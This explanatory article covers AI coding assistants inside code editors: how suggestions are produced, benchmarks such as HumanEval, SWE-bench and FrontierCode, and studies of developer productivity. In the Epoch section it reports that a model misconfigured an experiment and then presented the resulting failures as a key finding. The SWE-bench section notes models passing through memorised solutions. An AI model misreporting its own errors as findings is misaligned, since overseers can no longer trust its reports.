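# AI assistants built into working software: how coding assistants are evaluated and what studies of developers show

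## How an assistant inside a code editor differs from a chatbot

An AI coding assistant is a program that helps people write software. It uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people first used such models through chatbots, where the user types a question in a separate window and reads an answer. An embedded assistant is built into the program where the user already works, and it can read that work and often change it. For programmers, this program is a code editor or an integrated development environment (IDE), which adds tools for running and testing code. Office and design programs have embedded assistants too, but most of the research is about code.

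Coding assistants have come in three generations, all still in use. The first, autocomplete, proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, made it widely available with Copilot, which launched as a preview in June 2021 and went on general release a year later (GitHub, 2023). The second, the interactive agent, edits files and runs commands while the developer directs each step. The third, the autonomous agent, takes a whole task and returns a finished change for review.

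Usage has moved towards agents, at least in some products. Cursor, an editor built around AI, had 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users in March 2025, but by spring 2026 it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, according to company data reported by InfoQ (2026). Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its agent software (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), and most studies use the old name. People who choose Cursor are probably keener on agents than most programmers, though. GitHub's article on a newer autocomplete model, *The road to better completions*, calls completion Copilot's most widely used feature.

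### One suggestion, step by step

The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, introduces Copilot's suggestions with an exercise. A programmer writes a comment saying that a function should add up the numbers in a list and return zero if the list is empty, then types the function's first line and presses Enter. After a short pause, the missing lines may appear in grey at the cursor. JetBrains, which makes rival editors, has published a detailed account of what happens during the pause, and Copilot works similarly.

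The editor first determines whether to send the model a request. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier, called the trigger, that JetBrains runs before the model. The trigger uses about 120 currently available facts, including the programmer's typing speed, to estimate whether she would accept a suggestion at that moment. If she seems unlikely to accept one, the editor doesn't send the request.

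If the request goes ahead, the editor has to assemble a prompt, because the model sees nothing of the project except the text it receives. The lines before the cursor go in, and so do the lines after it. Models learn to use both through "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which they practise on files whose middle part the trainers have cut out. The editor then searches the rest of the project for code that might help. In the most elaborate method that Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, describe for JetBrains's own models, the search starts with the files nearest to the current one, counting steps from folder to folder, and adds files that the programmer has opened recently. It slices these files into overlapping blocks of lines and scores each block against the code around the cursor:

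similarity(x, y) = |Cx ∩ Cy| / |Cx ∪ Cy|

Here Cx and Cy are the sets of tokens, or short fragments of text, in the two pieces of code. Two pieces with ten distinct tokens each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or one third. The highest-scoring blocks go into the prompt. The measure doesn't account for what the code means, but it takes almost no time to compute.

Choosing which code to include in the prompt matters a good deal. *Mellum*'s prompt can hold about 8,000 tokens, far less than a large project. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025), which describes a contest for methods of choosing this context, cites evidence that a smaller model with better context can outperform a larger one. The first version of Copilot read only the current file. When GitHub added matching code from the programmer's other open files, the share of suggestions that users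 accepted rose by 5% in relative terms, and fill-in-the-middle added another 10%.

The assistant then calls the model, under a tight time limit. JetBrains aimed to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, and Pavlichenko and colleagues report a typical time of 400 milliseconds, rising to 700 at busy hours. This limit favours small models. The JetBrains model has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Chat models are usually too slow and too expensive for the job, and GitHub found that they also put code in slightly the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it.

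When the answer arrives, the editor trims it to a single block, such as the body of one loop. A second classifier, the filter, then decides whether to show it. The filter has more information than the trigger because it can examine the suggestion itself. JetBrains also discards code that would not compile. De Moor and colleagues report that only 31% of model calls lead to a displayed suggestion and that programmers accept 31% of those, so about one call in ten ends in accepted code.

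The programmer then decides what to do with the suggestion. In VS Code she can press Tab to accept the grey text, press Escape to dismiss it, take only the next word or line, or keep typing. She may still rewrite or delete accepted code a minute later. The editor can record much of this automatically, and such records are known as telemetry. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes an extension that logged the length of each suggestion, the time until the developer accepted or rejected it, and the outcome, without storing any code. Telemetry depends on choices about what to count. This extension counted thirty seconds of inactivity as a rejection, so a programmer who spent forty seconds thinking about a good suggestion would have been recorded as rejecting it.

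Newer autocomplete also predicts changes away from the cursor. When a programmer renames a variable in one place, GitHub Copilot's "next edit suggestions" can offer to rename it elsewhere. Pressing Tab moves the cursor to the proposed edit, and pressing it again accepts the change.

### Acceleration and exploration

The same grey text can serve different purposes. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, 15 of them from universities, use the early Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each on set tasks in four programming languages. The participants talked through what they were doing. The researchers labelled the recordings and built a theory from the labels, changing the tasks as they went to test it.

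"Grounded Copilot" describes two modes in which programmers use an assistant. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses the assistant to write it faster. In one of the paper's examples, a confident Python programmer who is splitting text into parts glances at a short suggestion for a fraction of a second, sees the function call he expected and presses Tab. In exploration, the programmer does not know how to proceed. In the paper's example, a newcomer to data science wants to draw a histogram with an unfamiliar library. She writes her request as a comment, opens a panel of up to ten alternatives, compares the first three, copies part of one and runs it to see whether the chart looks right.

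The study does not show how common each mode is among working programmers, and its participants used a tool that is now old. The distinction has lasted because it affects how to interpret any measurement. Spending a long time looking at a suggestion is a failure in acceleration, where the goal is speed, but normal in exploration. Exploration also resembles chat, even when no chat window is open. Describing how novices work may require further categories. De Moor and colleagues cite research on beginners who slowly accepted one suggestion after another, or moved from one unsuitable suggestion to the next and ended up debugging in circles.

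### What agents add

An agent can take many steps in response to one request. VS Code's *Understand AI agents* gives the example of a developer who asks for validation on a web form, so that the form rejects bad input. The agent finds the form, reads the related code and tests, edits the form, adds tests and runs them. If a test fails, the model receives the error message as new context, and the agent makes another change and tries again. The software that runs this loop and connects the model to its tools is called the harness. VS Code lets users choose a harness from GitHub, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as a model, so two people using the same model may have rather different assistants.

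An interactive agent runs this loop while the developer watches. She can require approval before certain actions, redirect the agent or stop it, although stopping it does not undo its earlier actions. An autonomous agent runs the loop without her. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes the usual sequence for Copilot's cloud agent. The developer assigns it an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent works in an isolated environment on GitHub's servers, where it can change many files and run tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the main codebase, and revises the change in response to their comments. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each session is limited to 59 minutes, one repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) and one pull request.

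Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, distinguish AI IDEs from autonomous agents by how much guidance they need, how much of the codebase they work on, whether they plan in several steps, and whether they deliver suggestions or pull requests. The two kinds now overlap in VS Code, which offers suggestions, an agent beside the code and delegated tasks. The VS Code team advises users to combine these as the work changes. A developer might delegate a bug fix, finish it by hand with autocomplete and ask an interactive agent to write the tests. A study that counts her as a user of only one of these tools will miss most of how she worked.

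### Compared with a chat window

The table sets the three generations beside a plain chatbot, one with no access to the user's files.

| | Chat window | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The user asks | The editor, usually unasked | The user, who then steers | The user, a schedule or an event |
| What the system sees | What the user types or pastes | Code near the cursor and related files | Files it opens, results of commands it runs | The task and the repository |
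| Interruption | The user leaves the code to ask | Grey text appears while the user is thinking | The agent asks for approval or direction | Finished work waits for review |
| How output enters the work | The user copies it | One key press | The agent edits files; the user checks | A pull request |
| Trace for measurement | A conversation, seldom tied to the code | Each display and each response | A session; only saved changes last | Saved changes, logs and a pull request |

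Interruption is the hardest of these differences to measure. An assistant inside the editor saves developers from switching to another window. In *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), developers at the bank BNY Mellon said they used to break off work to ask colleagues or search the web, and that Copilot had made much of this unnecessary. But autocomplete, unlike a chatbot, makes suggestions all day without being asked. A badly timed suggestion distracts the programmer even when it is rejected, and logs of accepted code don't record the distraction. With agents, the distraction comes from supervising them. Truell and Asif, in *Meet the new Cursor*, admit that engineers are still "micromanaging individual agents" while trying to keep track of several conversations and jumping between windows.

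The traces these tools leave determine what researchers can study. Autocomplete produces thousands of small, uniform events that suit statistical analysis, but usually only the vendor can see them. GitHub points out that the decisions made in a session with an interactive agent are lost unless someone saves them with the code. Autonomous agents often leave publicly visible marks on their work. Agarwal and colleagues identified agents' pull requests from the names of branches (working copies of the code), author accounts and standard lines such as "Generated with Claude Code". Code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot carries no such mark, so a project with no visible sign of AI use may still contain a lot of AI-generated code.

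### From written code to used software

A developer's code goes through several steps before it reaches users. She first saves a set of changes as a commit, normally on a branch, so that unfinished work cannot break the shared version. When the branch is ready, she opens a pull request. Automated checks compile the code and run tests, and colleagues read the change in a step called code review. If they ask for corrections, she makes more commits and they review it again. Once they approve, someone merges the change into the main codebase, and a release delivers it to users, sometimes within minutes and sometimes months later.

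Assistants help with different parts of the path from writing code to shipping it. Autocomplete speeds up only the typing at the start. According to GitHub, a developer who uses an assistant in her editor still has to create the branch, describe the commits, open and describe the pull request, get a review and iterate. GitHub's cloud agent takes over several of these steps, but a person still has to judge the result. InfoQ reports that autonomous cloud agents write 35% of the pull requests merged by Cursor's own engineering team, each of which had to pass whatever checks the company applies. If reviewers were already busy, faster coding lengthens their queue, and studies of adoption have found that the amount of code written increases more than the amount of software shipped.

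A count taken early in the process is therefore a poor guide to the final result. Commits measure saved work and merged pull requests measure work that a project accepted, but neither shows whether the software does anything its users wanted.

### What an evaluation has to establish

An evaluation of an embedded assistant measures a combination of a model, the tool around it, a person and a codebase. In GitHub's experiment with open files, one part changed while the model stayed the same. The human parts vary at least as much. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys of users and related research, and concluded that gains depend on the task, the developer's expertise and the organisation. Most of the surveys were short-term and concerned ChatGPT or Copilot, with very little on agents. The same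 request to an assistant can also produce different code each time, whereas an ordinary formatting tool, as Chen and colleagues note, always turns the same input into the same output.

Then there is the matter of what should improve. The most widely used answer in this field is the SPACE framework, which Nicole Forsgren, Margaret-Anne Storey and four colleagues published in February 2021, before Copilot appeared. Its name comes from five dimensions of developer productivity:

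- **Satisfaction and well-being**: how content and healthy developers are in their work.
- **Performance**: the outcome, such as whether the software is reliable and customers use it.
- **Activity**: counts of things done, such as commits or code reviews.
- **Communication and collaboration**: how well people share knowledge and fit their work together.
- **Efficiency and flow**: how far work proceeds without interruptions and delays.

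SPACE's creators advise measuring at least three dimensions and including at least one thing that only developers themselves can report. They give no formula for combining the results, and they regard conflict between measures as useful. Chen and colleagues found such a conflict among BNY Mellon developers who rated both their satisfaction with Copilot and the time it saved them. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week.

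Engineering Enablement's *Five years later* records a 2026 discussion in which the six authors looked back. They thought the dimensions had held up. Activity worried them most, because one developer with a group of agents can now produce an enormous number of pull requests, and the count is almost no indication of their quality. If they were writing today, they would give more room to trust, the loss of skills, and whether teams still understand code that AI wrote for them.

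Let Y(1) be the hours a task takes with the assistant and Y(0) the hours the same task would take without it. The time saved is Y(0) − Y(1), but even with a good measure, nobody can observe both numbers, because once the developer has done the task one way, the other time is counterfactual. Sometimes the task would not be done at all without the assistant, as with the backlog jobs that GitHub suggests giving its agent. It therefore helps to distinguish the speed gain, which is how much less time a given task takes, from the value gain, which is how much more useful work a person produces once the choice of tasks changes as well.

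Comparing users with non-users does not show how the users would have performed without the assistant, because of selection effects. Keen developers may adopt first and may have been faster all along, and people may save the assistant for tasks that suit it. One remedy is to compare similar cases. Agarwal and colleagues matched 401 code repositories where an agent was the first visible AI tool with 606 others that had the same main language and a similar history of activity. Such matching can balance only recorded characteristics, which do not include a team's enthusiasm.

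A randomised experiment deals with the problem more directly by assigning the assistant to developers or tasks at random, so that keenness and skill are, on average, spread evenly across both groups. The difference between the groups' average results then estimates the assistant's average effect. Software companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, by giving two random sets of users different versions of a product.

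One group can still end up with better developers by chance, especially when the groups are small. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. Suppose an experiment finds a speed gain of 10%, with a 95% interval from −5% to 25%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes both a slowdown and a large gain. When a 95% interval excludes zero, researchers usually call the result statistically significant.

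JetBrains's tests of its two classifiers show how much sample size matters. De Moor and colleagues measured the share of all code that came from completion. This share fell by 14% in a test of the filter for Python with 205 users, but the fall was not statistically significant. In a test of the trigger with 3,511 users, the share fell by 2.4%, which was statistically significant. The 14% fall may well be real, but 205 users were too few to tell.

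In the trigger test, the classifier blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions the model generated per user fell by only 13.8%. When a request gets no answer, the programmer keeps typing, which triggers new requests. Replaying old logs cannot reproduce this effect, because the programmers in them were working without the classifier.

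## What benchmarks without a user can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Most coding benchmarks involve no developer. A program gives each task to a model, runs the code the model returns and counts the successes. The scores measure the model and, for agents, the harness around it, but not the user or her codebase.

### From single functions to whole projects

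*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark together with Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, which the researchers wrote by hand so that they would not be in the model's training data. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An answer counts as correct if it passes unit tests, which are small programs that call the function with known inputs and check the outputs. Researchers had often scored generated code by its similarity to a reference answer, which penalises correct solutions that are written differently.

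Because a model's answers vary, the paper also defined pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The evaluator generates n attempts, counts the c that pass, and computes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two pass. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 40% here. The more obvious calculation for pass@2, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 64% and is too low on average.

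Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each (pass@1). With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct answer for 70.2%. A programmer benefits from the higher figure only if something, such as a set of tests, picks out the correct answer, and she rarely has tests for a function she is still writing. Autocomplete normally shows one suggestion, so pass@1 is the relevant number for it.

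HumanEval is no longer a useful measure of progress, since leading models were solving more than 90% of it by 2024. It also had too few tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote about 80 times as many and found that many answers that had passed the original tests were wrong.

HumanEval's problems are also self-contained, and most working code isn't. A line in an invoicing program may call a function from another file, and nobody can complete it correctly without knowing what that function expects. CrossCodeEval (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models at places where the right completion depends on another file in the project. These places were identified by a program that analyses code without running it. Models did very badly when the prompt contained only the current file, and clearly better when it included related code from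 other files. RepoBench (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) separates two possible causes of failure. One task is to find the useful code in other files, another is to predict the next line once that code is in the prompt, and a third combines them. An assistant that fails only on the combined task probably needs a better search, and a new model may not help much.

Both benchmarks again score how closely a suggestion resembles the original line, because running a half-finished project is difficult. They count exact matches and measure edit similarity, which reflects how many characters someone would have to change to turn the suggestion into the original. If the original is "price * quantity" and the model writes "quantity * price", the suggestion does not count as an exact match, although the result is the same.

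### Repairs to real projects, and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair a project, a task closer to what agents do. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, including 850 from Django, a web toolkit (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

Each problem starts from an issue that a project has already resolved through a pull request. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of edits. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), two sets of tests determine the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passed and should still pass, which guards against fixes that break something else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only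 if all of them pass.

Many of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to check 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted the score in most of their announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

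At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In a problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

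About 82 problems in *SWE-bench Verified*, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, not far above the best result at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or their solutions in training. This is hard to prevent because the 12 projects are public. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID, reproduced the human repair down to the line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning described that parameter as added in a later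 version of Django. Flawed tests increase the advantage that contamination gives, because a model that has memorised the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct answer.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the recommendation didn't last long. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Some of the errors favoured the models. For 9.4% of the problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

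OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and traced the problem to the use of tests from pull requests. A developer writes those tests to check her own change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to define every acceptable solution. The company now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch.

Two published scores may not be comparable even when the problems are sound. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. Willison welcomed the official leaderboard's results that month partly because the AI companies had not produced them. The leaderboard ran every model through the same small agent, which allows a fair comparison of models but provides weaker evidence about the products that developers buy.

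### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Tests check how code behaves, but the maintainers who look after an open-source project and decide what goes into it also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference by asking four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025.

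The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

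Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the bug. The comparison is harsh on the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can answer a reviewer's comments and try again. However, METR also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The result is solid evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work a model produces, but newer models may do better. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which automated tests miss.

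Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has turned the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder one from October. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the marking criteria. Some criteria are "blocking", and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted total of the criteria they meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project originally merged.

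FrontierCode's instructions leave a lot out, as a colleague's would. An issue may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, and a thorough agent is expected to find and fix both. Cognition contrasts such instructions with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands. That task specifies which features of a library to rebuild, which to leave out, and that the result must run 5,000 times faster.

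| Model (developer) | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 44.2% | 17.7% |

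These are Cognition's figures for October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A patch that meets the blocking criteria can still earn only part of the marks, so none of these percentages is a merge rate.

The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from 11 points on FrontierCode 1.1 to 28 on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, and models that had scored nearly the same moved apart. The clearest case is Cognition's own SWE-2, which dropped from third to sixth. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) put it within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, but also reports that it scored 27.3% on the latest Terminal-Bench, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode, though it did publish SWE-2's drop in rank. Outside scrutiny is limited so far, and Epoch AI's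 page on *FrontierCode 1.1* marks that version "Not enough info".

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI has tried grading models as it would grade its own staff, on work that is only partly programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from building interactive data tools to designing research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

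Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A tidy write-up makes a mistake like this harder to notice, and so harder to correct.

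Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. So two models with similar benchmark results can differ widely on a particular employer's work.

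However, the finding that no model met the standard should be interpreted with care. Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed as models master them, the remaining set will always make full automation look some way off.

### The same editor with different models

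All these tests end once the model has produced its output. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when programmers use that output. They built a browser-based code editor that could connect to different models and randomly assigned 213 programmers to one of seven conditions: no assistant, autocomplete from one of three models, or a chat panel with one of three models. The models were two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama (7 billion and 34 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers later added a GPT-4o group, bringing the total to 243 programmers.

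Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many Python tasks as they could. The tasks included small algorithm puzzles, changes to existing code and data handling. Unit tests determined when a task was complete, much as in HumanEval, but a person was responsible for the final answer.

Programmers without an assistant took about 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with the larger CodeLlama took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama took about 10 seconds more. Programmers worked faster with models that scored better on benchmarks, but the time saved was not proportional to the scores. GPT-3.5 led the larger CodeLlama on the benchmarks by much more than the larger CodeLlama led the smaller one. Yet programmers with GPT-3.5 were only 14 seconds faster per task than those with the larger CodeLlama, who were about 74 seconds faster than those with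 the smaller one.

The original seven conditions had about 30 people each, so the exact differences between them are uncertain, and all of these models are now old. The design is still useful because random assignment avoids selection effects.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. How often they accepted autocomplete suggestions and copied code from the chat panel correlated with how helpful they judged the assistant, but not reliably with how fast they worked. They also found chat significantly more helpful than autocomplete, even though the two affected their speed in similar ways. This is a reason for caution about rankings based on preference, such as Copilot Arena, which asks developers to choose between suggestions from two models, because developers can like a suggestion that later slows them down.

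### Why a better score may not save time

Benchmarks have advantages over experiments with developers for choosing between models. An evaluator can rerun the same tasks on every new model, or change the harness and hold everything else constant. Good tasks take a long time to build (Cognition's took 40 hours each), but running them requires no participants. An experiment with developers, such as those METR has run, takes far longer, and a newer model may have replaced the one under study by the time the results appear.

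Benchmarks of isolated completions don't measure timing, among other things. A suggestion gets the same score whether it would have arrived when the programmer was stuck or in the middle of a thought. JetBrains's trigger would get no credit for holding back a correct suggestion at a bad moment, and the score doesn't include the time a developer loses to an interruption.

Checking has a cost too, and simple arithmetic shows how it can cancel out a good score. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand, the assistant gets it right with probability p, and the developer needs R minutes to check the attempt. If she starts again by hand whenever the attempt is wrong, her expected time is:

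R + (1 − p) × H

The assistant saves time only if R, the time needed to check its work, is less than p × H, its chance of success multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. Suppose a developer has a 30-minute task and the assistant has a 60% chance of success. If the task is a change to a web page that she can check in 5 minutes, she will spend 17 minutes on average. If it is a change to payment code that takes 20 minutes to check, she will spend 32 minutes on average, which is slower than working alone. The benchmark score is 60% in both cases. The formula assumes that she catches every error, which favors the assistant, and that a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping, which counts against it.

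A developer who knows the codebase well can check a model's change quickly, but she could also have written it quickly herself. A newcomer takes longer to do either and may not notice a wrong answer. Which of them gains more from the same model depends on the size of these differences, which no test without a user can measure.

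## What usage logs show about suggestions

Unlike most benchmarks, usage logs show how programmers respond to suggestions. They cover real projects, often from thousands of people, and a vendor can collect them cheaply. For each autocomplete suggestion, the editor can record whether it appeared, whether the programmer accepted it, whether she then edited it, and how much of it remained minutes later.

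*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) counted these events for 2,047 GitHub Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022. The researchers all worked at GitHub, and Copilot was still a free preview.

| Event | Average per user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Opportunity for a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 |
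| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

An opportunity is a moment when the editor's rules allow a suggestion, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. "Mostly unchanged" means the programmer's edits amount to less than a third of the text. After ten minutes, about half of the accepted suggestions were unchanged, and about three quarters were at least mostly unchanged.

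The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts, here 27%. If GitHub had divided by opportunities instead, the figure would have been about 4%. The usual rate depends heavily on how often the editor shows suggestions, so it is a poor way to compare the quality of two products' models. Customers may not have the figure. Chen and colleagues considered using acceptance rates in their study at BNY Mellon but could not obtain them reliably for all of the bank's engineers.

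### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users to find out which of its many usage measures, if any, reflected a benefit to the programmer. The table covers the 2,047 users whose answers it could match to telemetry. They rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale. Ziegler and colleagues averaged each person's answers into one score and compared the scores with each usage measure.

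Acceptance rate predicted the score best, with a correlation of 0.24. Characters accepted per hour had a correlation of 0.16, and the share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected code that a programmer later deletes to count against the tool. They concluded that a rough suggestion can be a good starting point, perhaps better than a correct but obvious line that saves only a few keystrokes.

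A correlation of 0.24 is weak, since squaring it shows that acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores. The scores also measure perceived productivity, and nobody timed any work. A programmer who likes Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly, whether or not she finishes sooner. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a small experiment in which people were enthusiastic about Copilot but completed their tasks no faster. They also point out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident will not be especially productive. Selection effects are likely too, since only about one in eight of the people GitHub wrote to were in the analysis.

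Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tool. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends but 21.2% during weekday working hours. The hour itself mattered very little, but people accepted more when they worked at their own usual times. JavaScript and Python programmers had higher rates than others. A two-point fall in a team's acceptance rate may reflect a change of project.

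### The checking that logs miss

Telemetry records events, such as a suggestion appearing or a programmer pressing a key, but not what the programmer does between them. To find out, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked programmers to label their own activity. They gave 21 people at Microsoft, from interns to senior engineers, a programming task of up to 20 minutes each, using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Straight afterwards, the participants watched a recording of their own screen, cut into segments at each logged event, and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. The researchers call this labelling scheme CUPS, short for "CodeRec User Programming States".

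Participants spent the most time checking suggestions, at 22.4% of the average session, followed by writing new code at 14%. Altogether, they spent 51.5% of their time on activities that exist only because of the assistant, such as checking and correcting its suggestions, waiting for them, and writing comments to prompt them.

The study established that reading is a large part of working with autocomplete, but not that Copilot wasted half the session. No participant worked without Copilot for comparison, and time spent reading a suggestion may replace time spent writing the same code or searching for it on the web. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and experienced users may check suggestions faster.

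It also found that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion first and examined it later, either because the editor shows accepted code in colour instead of grey or because they wanted to see what Copilot would offer next. A log doesn't show the later reading, so these acceptances look the same as those of suggestions checked beforehand. For suggestions checked later, the time between display and acceptance averaged 3.25 seconds. With the later checking included, the average was 15.21 seconds. Participants went on to edit 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting.

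Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend counting the suggestions that survive in the code for a set time, such as ten minutes. In GitHub's survey, however, acceptance was more closely related than survival to how productive people felt. The two are compatible because survival is a better record of what the assistant contributed to the code, but may still be a poor guide to whether people enjoyed using it or got ideas from it.

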